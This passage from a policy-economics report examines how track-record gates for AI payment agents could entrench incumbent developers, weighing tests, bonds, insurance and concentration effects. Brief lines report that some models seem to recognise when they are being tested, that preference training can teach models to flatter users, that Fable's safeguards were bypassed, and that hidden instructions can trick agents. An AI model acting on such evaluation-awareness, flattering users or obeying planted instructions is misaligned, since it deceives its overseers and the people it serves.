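where $v_j$ is a baseline share that the platform assigns to it and $\alpha$ is the weight on observed behaviour. If the platform gives all agents the same baseline and sets $\alpha$ at 0.85, a newcomer's usage score is at least 15% of the average. The platform can also raise the baseline for newcomers with an outside certificate.

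The guarantee covers only the score. In the proposal, an agent that needs help chooses a supplier at random, with odds that favor popular and highly ranked suppliers but include a small extra chance for every supplier. Suppose that extra chance accounts for 1% of 100,000 daily jobs, spread evenly over 1,000 suppliers. A newcomer would get one such job a day and need 82 years to complete 30,000. If the platform instead reserved these jobs for 20 newcomers, each would get 50 a day and finish in 600 days.

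### Tests instead of service: the Boeing 777

Aviation has a gate much like the one for payments, and regulators once let an aircraft through it based on tests. American rules require a twin-engine airliner to stay within an hour's flight of a suitable airport, in case an engine fails, unless the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises it to fly farther away. Without that authorisation, it cannot fly many direct ocean routes.

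Airliners originally earned the exemption through service on other routes. According to the Federal Register (2003), a combination of aircraft and engine normally needed 250,000 engine hours in the world fleet before it could fly up to 120 minutes from an airport. It then needed at least a year at 120 minutes to qualify for 180. The guidance allowed fewer hours if the manufacturer could offer something to make up for the shortfall.

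Boeing wanted 180 minutes for its new 777 from the first day. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (1994) set out what the company had to do instead:

- Design the engines and their systems to prevent shutdowns in flight. Earlier designs only had to survive them.
- Show how the design avoided faults that had caused shutdowns or diversions on earlier aircraft.
- Run an engine through 3,000 simulated flights on the ground, and fly a complete aircraft 1,000 times as an airline would, including some flights with a heavily used engine.
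- Have no more problems in these tests, and no worse ones, than airliners that already had the 180-minute approval.
- Fix every problem that could affect safety on long routes before approval, and report new ones promptly afterwards.

These tests could not prove that the engines were reliable enough. The service standard for 180 minutes was 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours, or one in 50,000 hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that would take 150,000 hours without a shutdown. Even if each of the 1,000 flights had lasted ten hours, the two engines would have run for a combined 20,000 hours. When an objector raised this, the FAA agreed that the tests would not yield a statistically meaningful failure rate.

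The agency approved the plan anyway because it knew a lot about how engines fail. Most problems in service came from flaws in design or manufacturing, which thorough testing can find, and 99% of the problems that had led to shutdowns on comparable aircraft had appeared within 3,000 flights. The agency also distrusted failure rates from small fleets. Four months after the Airbus A320 entered service, one version had a shutdown rate seven times the 180-minute standard. But it had only two shutdowns in its first two years, and its rate fell below the standard as the fleet flew more hours. One early failure would make a small AI developer's failure rate misleadingly high in the same way.

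The FAA granted the 777 the full 180 minutes as it entered service with United Airlines in 1995. Aviation Week's *FAA Grants Full ETOPS To Boeing 777, United; JAA Plans 120-Minute Limit* notes that approval normally came in stages. European regulators had said they would allow no more than 120 minutes at first, and the journalist Guy Norris reported that they wanted 50,000 engine hours in service before granting 180 minutes to the version with General Electric engines. Some pilots and passenger groups criticised the quick American approval, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Boeing Gets Critical Boost For Its Two-Engine 777 Jet* (1995).

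Boeing (2011) reported that by late 2011 the 777 had made more than two million flights under these rules, and that the FAA had just approved routes up to 330 minutes from an airport. The flight count doesn't give a failure rate, but regulators are very unlikely to have extended the limit that far if the early approval had gone badly.

The 777 was a new product, but Boeing was an incumbent. The special conditions required it to examine design, manufacturing and operating problems on its earlier aircraft. A company building its first airliner would have had no such history, although it could have drawn on its parts suppliers' service records. The case is therefore closest to that of an established AI developer that wants its new model to skip probation. Each airline also needed its own approval to fly long routes, much as a payment network might test both a model and the startup that deploys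 it.

### How much of this carries over to AI agents

A small developer can have its agent tested without waiting for customers. If a simulated payment takes a minute, 100 copies of the agent can complete 30,000 payments in five hours, and an independent tester can check the results against known answers. The tester can also make every payment difficult, whereas five months of supervised work might include only a few hundred difficult payments.

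Knowing what to test is harder. The FAA could say that 3,000 flights would reveal nearly all causes of shutdowns because airlines had already flown similar aircraft for years and reported what broke. AI agents have no comparable history of failures, and most of the failures recorded so far are probably in incumbents' logs. A gatekeeper could require all developers to report serious failures, then add each one to the test. Incumbents might resist this because they would be helping to build the test that admits their competitors.

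Some AI models also seem to recognise when they are being tested, which an engine can't do. Criminals, unlike the weather an aircraft flies through, will look for whatever the test left out, so a good result against last year's invoice frauds may be weak evidence of how a model will handle this year's.

A test result can also stop being useful even when neither the agent nor the test has changed. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* separates the validity of evidence from its applicability. Its example is a trading agent that passed an evaluation under certain assumptions about market volatility. In a severe disruption, the evaluation is still valid but no longer supports letting the agent trade alone, so the system might lower the agent's position limits or require human approval. A payment network that relied on tests could similarly list the conditions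 they covered and bring back supervision when conditions fall outside that list. For a newcomer, that is a much smaller burden than five months of supervision for everything.

### Putting up money

A person with no credit history can often get a secured credit card by offering a deposit in place of a record. Someone who deposits $500 can typically borrow up to $500, and the deposit covers the bank if the borrower defaults. The borrower's payments go into a credit file, and once they form a long enough record, the bank may return the deposit.

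In AgentRank-UC, new identities for AI agents start with little influence and gain more over several reporting periods. Krishnamachari and Rajesh would let them gain influence faster if they put up a stake or offered technical proof of what software they were running.

A deposit works well for a credit card because the bank can't lose much more than the limit. An agent that pays bills with other people's money can lose far more than its owner earns from it. The newcomer is allowed 200 unsupervised payments a day of up to $100 each. If misuse could go unnoticed for five days, a bond that covered the whole loss would have to be $100,000. The incumbent, with 100,000 such payments a day, would need a bond of $50 million.

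| | Newcomer | Incumbent |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost of capital | 20% | 5% |
| Cost per payment of a bond that covers five days of payments | 27 cents | 7 cents |
| Cost per payment of a flat $1 million bond | $2.74 | 0.1 cents |

A bond proportional to volume costs the newcomer 20 cents more per payment than it costs an incumbent, entirely because investors charge the newcomer more for capital. A flat bond would shut the newcomer out. Regulators may prefer a flat bond because it is simple, and incumbents have good reason to agree.

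A smaller bond can still deter theft when combined with probation, and it can also discourage developers of unreliable agents from entering. Suppose a developer forfeits $10,000 for each serious failure. If its agent fails once in 100,000 payments, the expected loss is 10 cents a payment. If the agent fails once in 5,000, the expected loss is $2 a payment, more than the $1.50 that incumbents charge. The bond discourages these developers only if they know roughly how reliable their agents are. An overconfident developer will post the bond, lose the money, and frustrate its customers.

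### How an insurer might price a newcomer

A developer that can't afford to lock up $100,000 may be able to pay an insurer to take the risk, though such insurance is very new. In November 2026, the insurer Cowbell announced a policy for American businesses whose AI agents act on their behalf (Insurance Journal, *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs*, 2026). It covers situations that ordinary cyber and general liability policies don't, at a time when exclusions are becoming more common in standard policies (Rosanes, *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*, 2026). A month earlier, the San Francisco company Harbor had launched with $10 million to help businesses deal with the risks of AI agents (Insurance Journal, *Harbor Emerges From Stealth with $10M Funding to Handle AI-Agent Risk*, 2026).

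Insurers often have to price customers with little history. A standard method is to charge a newcomer the average for its class and to give its own record more weight as the record grows. With $n$ completed tasks, the weight on the developer's own experience is

$$Z = \frac{n}{n+k}$$

where a larger $k$ makes the insurer slower to change its mind. Suppose agents of this type fail once in 20,000 payments on average, each failure costs $10,000, and $k$ is 30,000. Leaving out the insurer's expenses and profit, the premiums would be:

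| Developer | Premium per payment |
|---|---|
| Newcomer on its first day | 50 cents |
| Newcomer after 30,000 clean payments | 25 cents |
| Newcomer after a clean first year (73,000 payments) | 15 cents |
| Newcomer after a first year with one serious failure | 24 cents |
| Incumbent with one failure in 100,000 payments | 10 cents |

The newcomer still pays for having no record, but it can sell unsupervised work from the start. A clean first year would cost it about $18,500 in premiums, compared with $60,000 for reviewing 30,000 payments. One failure raises its premium instead of making it start over.

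The example assumes that the insurer knows the average for the class, and with AI agents it may not. If it doesn't, it will probably charge more, limit what it covers, or insist on safeguards it understands, such as human approval. Snape (2026), in *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight*, reports a warning from the insurance broker Lockton that underwriting and pricing may have to change for autonomous transactions because human safeguards are losing their effect. If an insurer covered a newcomer only on condition that a person approved each payment, the newcomer's agent still couldn't make payments on its own.

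Shared models also make startups harder to insure, because insurance depends on few customers claiming at once. If 500 startups rent the same model, one flaw in it could produce 500 claims in the same week. An insurer worried about this may limit how many customers it accepts per model, which could favour startups that chose a less common one.

Insurance also compensates victims without necessarily preventing harm. A developer that no longer bears its losses has less reason to be careful, so insurers usually make the customer bear part of each loss. They may also inspect agents, since they lose money on bad ones. Disputes over what a policy covers could delay payment to victims. Rosanes (2026) warns in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that conventional policies were not written with AI agents in mind and that such disputes may already be forming. A payment network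 that accepted insurance in place of a record would first have to check what the policy excludes.

### Who should pay for the first tasks

None of these substitutes is as informative as watching the agent do real work, which costs $60,000 and takes five months in the payment example. As with Pallais's novices on oDesk, much of the benefit goes to later customers, so it makes little sense for the first customer to pay for it.

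The newcomer gains the most from its reviews, so it can reasonably pay something towards them if it has the money. The network could also charge everybody through a levy on payments. Its two developers make about 36.6 million payments a year, so 0.16 cents on each would cover one newcomer's reviews. If the new competition then led the incumbent to cut its price by one cent per payment, customers would save about $365,000 a year.

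If all customers pay for the trial, its results should be open to all of them. The network should choose the reviewers, since a newcomer that hired its own would be tempted to pick lenient ones. A developer could still waste the customers' money by entering an agent it knew was bad.

### The case against helping newcomers

That last risk is central to the argument of *Infant-Industry Protection Reconsidered* (Grossman and Horn, 1988), which models temporary protection for new domestic firms that lose sales to foreign ones only because customers don't know them yet. In the model, such protection usually makes the country worse off, even though this seems like an ideal case for it.

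The model has two periods. Customers know the foreign firms' quality but can't see a domestic firm's until they have bought from it once, so all domestic firms sell at the same price in the first period. Some do careful work because they want customers to return. Others, which Grossman and Horn call "fly-by-night" firms, do the cheapest work possible and disappear.

Suppose a customer gains $1.00 on each task by buying from an established firm. Newcomers' work is worth $2.50 on average, so customers will pay an unknown firm up to $1.50. If the government adds a 30-cent subsidy, newcomers collect $1.80. This attracts an inefficient firm that spends $1.70 on careless work worth $1.00. Society loses 70 cents on the task, plus the $1.00 gain that the established firm would have provided.

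The subsidy doesn't make anyone more careful either, because careful and careless firms receive the same 30 cents. It does change who enters, and the last firm to enter tends to be worse than average. Grossman and Horn found that this holds whenever customers judge the average quality of newcomers correctly. Temporary help can do good if customers are so pessimistic that even the worst newcomer is better than they expect.

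Permanent support has mixed effects. A promise of future support can persuade more firms to be careful, because fly-by-night firms don't last long enough to collect it. But a government has little reason to keep that promise once the firms are established. And if careful firms can already distinguish themselves through a large investment, any support makes imitating them more attractive, which forces careful firms to invest even more.

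The objection applies directly to starting credit, which goes to good and bad newcomers alike. It is weaker against supervised trials. In the model, customers discover careless work only after it harms them. In a trial, a reviewer can stop a bad payment before it goes out, and the trial ends for agents that fail. The model also assumes that established firms compete perfectly with one another, so a newcomer can't bring prices down. That is a strong assumption for a market with a few large AI developers.

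Grossman and Horn concluded that policy should reward firms that invest in their reputations without encouraging the rest, but left it to others to find such a policy. A refund for newcomers comes close to meeting that goal. The newcomer would pay the $60,000 for reviewers, and the network would return it if the agent completed its first 30,000 tasks without a serious failure. An agent that fails once in 100,000 tasks has a 74% chance of earning the refund, which gives its developer an expected refund of about $44,000. For an agent that fails once in 5,000 tasks, the chance is 0.2% and the expected refund is about $150, so careless developers would have almost no reason to apply.

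The newcomer would still have to raise $60,000 and survive five months of supervised work. The network could lend it the money and forgive the loan if the newcomer succeeded, though some developers that failed would never repay.

### The substitutes side by side

The costs in this table come from the payment example.

| Substitute | Safety value | Cost to a small firm | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
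| Starting credit | None of its own, since it adds no evidence | Almost nothing | Bad newcomers get it too, and cheats return for more |
| Independent tests before release | High for known faults that a tester can reproduce | A test fee, but no wait for customers | Misses new attacks and changed conditions; the agent may recognise the test |
| Bond | Deters misuse and covers losses up to its amount | 27 cents a payment if it scales with volume, $2.74 if it is a flat $1 million | The damage exceeds the bond, or a flat amount keeps small firms out |
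| Insurance | Compensates victims and gives the insurer a reason to inspect | 50 cents a payment at first, 15 cents after a clean year | One flaw hits many policies at once; exclusions leave victims unpaid |
| Supervised trial | Evidence from real work, with mistakes stopped on the way | $60,000 and five months, less if others share the bill | Reviewers miss failures; a subsidy without conditions attracts careless firms |

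## Effects on concentration among AI developers

If a track record is the only way to qualify for autonomy, the developers already in the market could keep it to themselves. How much that would matter depends on how many strong developers there are and how quickly others can catch up with them.

### Who sells AI to businesses

Ramp, which handles card payments and invoices for businesses, tracks which AI developers its customers pay. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, reports that 44.8% of those customers paid Anthropic in October and 40.6% paid OpenAI. SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, was far behind at 6.3%, but it had gained 2.2 percentage points in a month. However, SpaceXAI is not a small startup and, like most entrants to eBay's submarkets, was already established elsewhere.

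Many firms pay more than one developer, so these figures are not market shares. Only 56.8% of Ramp's customers paid for AI, so at least 28.6% paid both Anthropic and OpenAI. Kharazian's earlier count, in *Anthropic's breakout month*, put that group at 16%, twice its share a year before. The Decoder notes that the data lean heavily towards American companies and show which companies pay but not how much. Such figures may also understate Google's position, since it builds its Gemini models into Gmail and other products.

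A lead in business AI has so far been quite easy to lose. According to The Decoder, Anthropic overtook OpenAI on this measure only in April 2026, after quadrupling its share in a year.

Companies that build on other firms' models are more dependent on those firms. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, name Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the dominant suppliers, and all three also sell applications that compete with their customers' products. In mid-2025 Anthropic cut off the coding startup Windsurf from its Claude models after reports that OpenAI might buy the company. A startup that passed a reputation gate because of a rented model's record could lose both the model and the record this way. Ramzanali and Wheeler want to bar model suppliers from discriminating against customers that compete with them.

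Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are an alternative to these suppliers. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the time since a proprietary model first reached the same score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Proprietary developers may have reached those scores earlier with unreleased models. The research group Epoch AI (2026) found an average lag of four months between January and May. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a longer lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity.

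Few businesses seem to use open-weight models. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) puts the share at no more than 6.4% of Ramp customers that spend on AI, although payment data may miss firms that run a model on their own computers. An open-weight model can therefore be close to the frontier and still have little work from which to build a record.

### How autonomy, work and data feed one another

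An agent that needs no approval is cheaper to use because nobody has to pay reviewers, so it attracts more work. The extra tasks lengthen its record, which may earn it still more autonomy. They also give its developer data for finding faults and training better models, which make fewer mistakes and so improve the record further.

For a newcomer the same loop can run backwards. In the payment example, it needs 30,000 supervised tasks and starts with 200 a day. Suppose a share $d$ of its remaining work moves to the incumbent every day. The number of tasks it will ever complete is then

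$$200 + 200(1-d) + 200(1-d)^2 + \dots = \frac{200}{d}$$

If $d$ is 1%, the total is 20,000, and the newcomer never passes.

| Newcomer's daily work | Wait to reach 30,000 tasks |
|---|---|
| Grows by 1% a day | 92 days |
| Stays at 200 tasks | 150 days |
| Shrinks by 0.5% a day | 277 days |
| Shrinks by 1% a day | Never |

The newcomer is permanently shut out if it loses more than about 18% of its work a month. If it grows instead, perhaps because it charges less, it gets past the barrier much sooner.

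The design of the gate also affects how long the feedback loop between track record and permissions lasts. With a single threshold, an incumbent gains no further permissions by completing more tasks, so a newcomer that passes the threshold has the same permissions as the incumbent. If spending limits keep rising as a developer's track record grows, the incumbent stays ahead.

There is little sign yet that autonomy is driving business use of AI. Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, reasons that agents working around the clock would spread AI use more evenly over the week. Sunday's share of weekly AI use on Ramp fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's share of card purchases. Stevens concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours. The data are better evidence that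 employees start this work than that they supervise it, since an agent launched on a weekday morning can run until lunch without anyone approving its actions.

### Separating reputation from data

An incumbent that has served more customers has a better-known name and more data. *The Perils of Exploration under Competition* (Aridor, Liu and colleagues, 2019) uses computer simulations to estimate the value of each advantage.

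In the model, two firms can each serve a customer in ten ways and don't know at first which works best. Two thousand customers arrive one at a time, and each picks the firm with the higher reputation score, which is the average satisfaction of that firm's last 100 customers. A firm learns only from its own customers. A "greedy" firm always does whatever has worked best so far, while an experimenting firm also tries other promising options. Experiments improve the service in the long run but disappoint some customers.

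Both firms start with 20 practice customers, and the incumbent serves another 200 before the newcomer arrives. To isolate the value of reputation, Aridor and colleagues made the incumbent forget what it had learned from those 200 customers but let it keep its score. To isolate the value of data, they let it keep the knowledge but left the 200 customers out of its score. The table gives the newcomer's share of customers in a market where the ten options differ widely in quality:

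| Incumbent's head start | Both firms greedy | Incumbent experiments, newcomer greedy | Both firms experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 71% | 50% |
| Reputation only | 33% | 34% | 2% |
| Data only | 33% | 15% | 1% |
| Reputation and data | 30% | 12% | 0.3% |

Reputation alone gave the incumbent at least about two-thirds of the market, even though it had learned nothing from its head start. Data gave it a larger advantage than reputation if it had experimented while alone in the market, and about the same advantage if it had always chosen the option that looked best at the time.

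Small early differences tended to become permanent. When an experimenting firm and a greedy one started together, customers stopped switching between them after 55 of the 2,000 arrivals on average. A firm that fell behind had fewer customers to learn from, so it fell further behind. This hurt experimenting firms most. They won only 29% of customers against a greedy rival. When one customer in ten chose at random, their share rose to 43%. A platform that sent some work to developers regardless of their scores might help good newcomers in the same way.

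Customers were better off when one firm first had the market to itself for a while than when both firms started together, because a firm without a rival could experiment and later offered better service.

The simulated firms cannot cut prices, and every customer follows the score except in the version with random choices. Both assumptions make it harder for newcomers to compete. Real newcomers can offer discounts, as the novices on the freelancing site did, so the percentages are a poor guide to what would happen among AI developers. Separating the two advantages is more useful, because it suggests that a reputation can protect an incumbent even where customers' data are worth little.

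### Measuring concentration

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, which adds up the squares of all firms' percentage shares. A monopoly scores $100^2 = 10{,}000$. Suppose four developers have 30%, 30%, 25% and 15% of the market:

$$30^2 + 30^2 + 25^2 + 15^2 = 2{,}650$$

If a gate shuts out the smallest firm and the others divide its customers in proportion to their size, their shares become 35.3%, 35.3% and 29.4%:

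$$35.3^2 + 35.3^2 + 29.4^2 \approx 3{,}360$$

Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equally large firms that would produce the same score. That number falls from 3.8 to 3.0.

The market shares in this example are invented, and Ramp's figures cannot replace them because those figures overlap. The example assumes that the smallest firm loses its entire share. If the gate applied only to unsupervised work, and such work made up a fifth of the market, the firm would keep its 15% of the rest, and the index would rise only to about 2,740. A reputation gate would therefore have little effect on overall concentration as long as people supervise most AI work, but its effect would grow as more work moved to unsupervised agents.

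The index does not measure the harm of excluding new developers. A developer that never gets its first customer has a market share of zero, so keeping it out leaves the score at 2,650.

### Why a lead in AI may not last

Training a leading model is very expensive, but answering one more question with it is cheap. Railways had a similar cost structure, and some legal scholars have concluded that AI may be a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several. Goldstein and Salib (2026) disagree in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, an essay in the *Minnesota Law Review*.

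Goldstein and Salib argue that training costs are modest compared with demand. GPT-5 may have cost $1 billion to train, by an estimate they cite, while OpenAI expected more than $13 billion in revenue in 2025. Catching up to an existing model also costs much less than developing the leading one. OpenAI spent more than $100 million training GPT-4, and the Chinese company DeepSeek later trained a better model for just over $5 million, not counting the research behind it. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that training costs halve every eight months. At that rate, matching a $1 billion model would cost $125 million two years later.

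They also doubt that customers' data matter much. Developers now improve their models mainly by training them on problems with checkable answers, in virtual environments that engineers build. Too much training on what users like can even make a model worse, for example by teaching it to flatter them. If this is right, the data part of the feedback loop is weak.

Goldstein and Salib's argument is less reassuring about track records, which cheap training cannot supply. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind a leading model when its weights came out in November. If a newcomer caught up that quickly and then had to complete 150 days of supervised payments, it could offer unsupervised work only 214 days after the leader reached that level. By then, the leader would probably have a better model. A reputation gate could therefore remove much of the competition from followers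 that their argument relies on.

The network could avoid most of that delay for open-weight models by keeping a single record for the weights, since every company's payments would then count towards it.

Goldstein and Salib also think a little market power may be useful, because a developer that expects a few months of high profits has a reason to invest in a better model, and followers then bring the price down. They would leave the market alone for now. A reputation gate that extended those months to years would upset the balance they describe between rewarding investment and lowering prices.

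### Safety rules that suit incumbents

In *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat*, Provos (2026) argues that safety rules protect an incumbent when they turn its existing safety programme into a legal condition for releasing a model. His example is Anthropic's proposed federal framework, under which large developers would have to accept outside evaluations and file regular reports, and courts could pause their future releases. Anthropic already pays for safety teams, evaluators and lawyers, while a rival might have to put all of these in place before it could sell anything.

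Provos adds that such rules can protect prices. The Chinese company Z.ai charged $4.40 per million output tokens (small units of text) for its open-weight GLM 5.2, compared with $50 for Anthropic's Fable 5. Delaying cheaper substitutes helps the developer of an expensive model keep more of its customers, whether or not it supports the rules for that reason.

In *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, Lyons (2026) similarly argues that incumbents can absorb the cost of government approval more easily than startups. If compliance cost $10 million a year, it would take 2% of revenue for a developer that earns $500 million and half of revenue for one that earns $20 million.

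Lyons would rely on lawsuits and on developers' wish to protect their reputations, rather than on approval. This may help newcomers less than he hopes, because if reputation is the main safeguard, customers have a good reason to choose a developer that already has one.

Neither Provos nor Lyons measures how many developers such rules would keep out, and both discuss costs that a well-funded newcomer could pay. A reputation gate is harder to pass with money alone, because a newcomer may be able to buy evaluations and legal advice but still has to find customers for 30,000 tasks.

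### The American controls of June 2026

The United States began to control the release of leading AI models in 2026. The immediate cause was Anthropic's Mythos model, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), President Trump's executive order of June 2 directed the Treasury and two security agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and decide which scores would make a model a "covered frontier model". Developers could choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before release.

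Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, and the whole public temporarily lost access. According to Provos, Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards, and Anthropic replied that less capable models could reproduce their findings.

On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request. The risk-analysis company RANE (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying such a process should not become "the long-term default". The government approved a broad release on July 8. In early August, the government reportedly finished the framework for voluntary reviews but did not publish it.

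Commentators disagree about whether this amounts to licensing. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that it does, because developers have seen what happened to Anthropic and will not feel free to refuse. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) takes the same view. By its own terms, however, the order authorises no mandatory licensing, and an article in Just Security argues that the president could not have imposed any without a legal basis. Both sides can be right, since one describes how the government behaves, which a developer planning a release has to worry about, and the other describes what the order permits.

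These controls depend on a model's capabilities and test performance and do not require a record of good behaviour, so they are evidence about gates in general rather than reputation gates in particular.

The evidence on whether gates protect incumbents is mixed. The first developers to suffer were the two market leaders, and a newcomer whose models are well behind the frontier probably falls outside the rules. If a leader is 93 days ahead of the best open-weight model, a 30-day review before release uses up about a third of that lead.

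Secrecy about the threshold probably favors large developers. A newcomer cannot prepare for a test whose threshold is classified, while a large developer that talks to officials regularly may learn roughly what they expect. Axios' *AI+ Government* described the government's approach as case-by-case interventions without clear rules. A reputation gate with a published threshold would at least let newcomers know how long they had to wait.

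### Rules that depend on a developer's size

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose regulating large developers instead of particular models. They suggest, for example, covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They prefer this to a threshold based on the computing power used in training, because developers keep finding other ways to improve their models. OpenAI's small o1-mini, for instance, could outperform many leading models at mathematics and programming but would almost certainly have fallen below a threshold that California considered in 2024.

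A high spending threshold exempts startups, which reduces the pressure towards concentration and lets regulators focus on a few firms. Anthropic's proposal also has a size test. Provos reports that it would cover developers that had trained a model using more than a certain amount of computing power and either earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research.

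Provos objects that the rules would start to apply to a challenger just as it became a serious competitor, possibly before it had any revenue. This objection is weaker than the one about startups, because a $10 million compliance programme adds only 1% to a $1 billion research budget.

A more serious problem is that a small developer's model can still be dangerous. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach may not be enough if such abilities spread widely.

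A developer's size is a better guide to risk when the danger comes from an agent's own mistakes. An agent that makes 200 small payments a day can do only limited damage, however much its developer spends on research. A payment network could therefore exempt developers below a certain daily volume from the full record requirement and apply it as they grow. Some customers might still avoid an exempt agent, but the rule would no longer prevent others from using it.

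### Whether fewer developers would be safer

A market with fewer developers would be easier to supervise. Regulators have few people who understand advanced AI, and they could examine three companies more thoroughly than thirty. But they can get this benefit without keeping anyone out, by using a size threshold to concentrate on the largest developers.

Having fewer rivals might also reduce the pressure to release models quickly. A developer that delays a release for another month of testing risks losing customers to a competitor that doesn't wait. But the number of developers is only a rough guide to this pressure. Two evenly matched companies may race harder than five unequal ones, and even if there were only two leaders, open-weight models three months behind would still put pressure on them.

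Profit margins may affect developers' honesty more than the number of rivals does. In Klein and Leffler's calculation, a seller stays honest only if its price is far enough above its costs (6% in the earlier example). Goldstein and Salib sketch a future in which competition cuts AI developers' profit margins to about 1%. If careless work saved as much as in that example, cheating would be profitable. This is a reason to let developers earn some profit, but it doesn't show that the profit has to come from keeping newcomers out.

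Concentration, on the other hand, increases the danger of shared failures. Suppose every model has a 1% chance each year of a fault that stops all its payments. If one model handles every payment, the whole system has a 1% chance of stopping each year. If three models handle a third each and fail independently, the chance that some payments stop rises to about 3%, but the chance that all three fail in the same year is only one in a million. The average loss is the same, but a country can cope with losing a third of its payments much more easily than with losing them all.

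Models from different developers are not fully independent, because developers use similar methods and data. Even so, a customer with a second supplier can switch to it, and many firms already pay both Anthropic and OpenAI. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that an attack on a single widely used system, such as hidden instructions that trick its agents, could make countless other systems malfunction.

Concentration can also weaken the gate. A threat to suspend a careless developer works only if others can take over its customers. With the four developers in the Herfindahl example, suspending one of the largest would require the other three to handle 43% more work. If the smallest had already left, the same suspension would require the remaining two to handle 55% more. With only two equal developers, the other would have to double its output. A payment network might then overlook failures for which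 it would have suspended a smaller firm, and the developer would have less reason to prevent them.

Large developers may also gain influence over the rules meant to restrain them, because they can afford lobbyists and employ many of the experts a government would want to consult. Incumbents that can meet the threshold within hours lose almost nothing if it doubles, so it matters who sets the threshold and who can change it.

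Governments can also exert political influence over developers. The Center for American Progress warns that a president could hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's, or secretly demand changes to a model's outputs as a condition of release. Such pressure would be easier to apply to three developers than to thirty, particularly if customers had no other suppliers.
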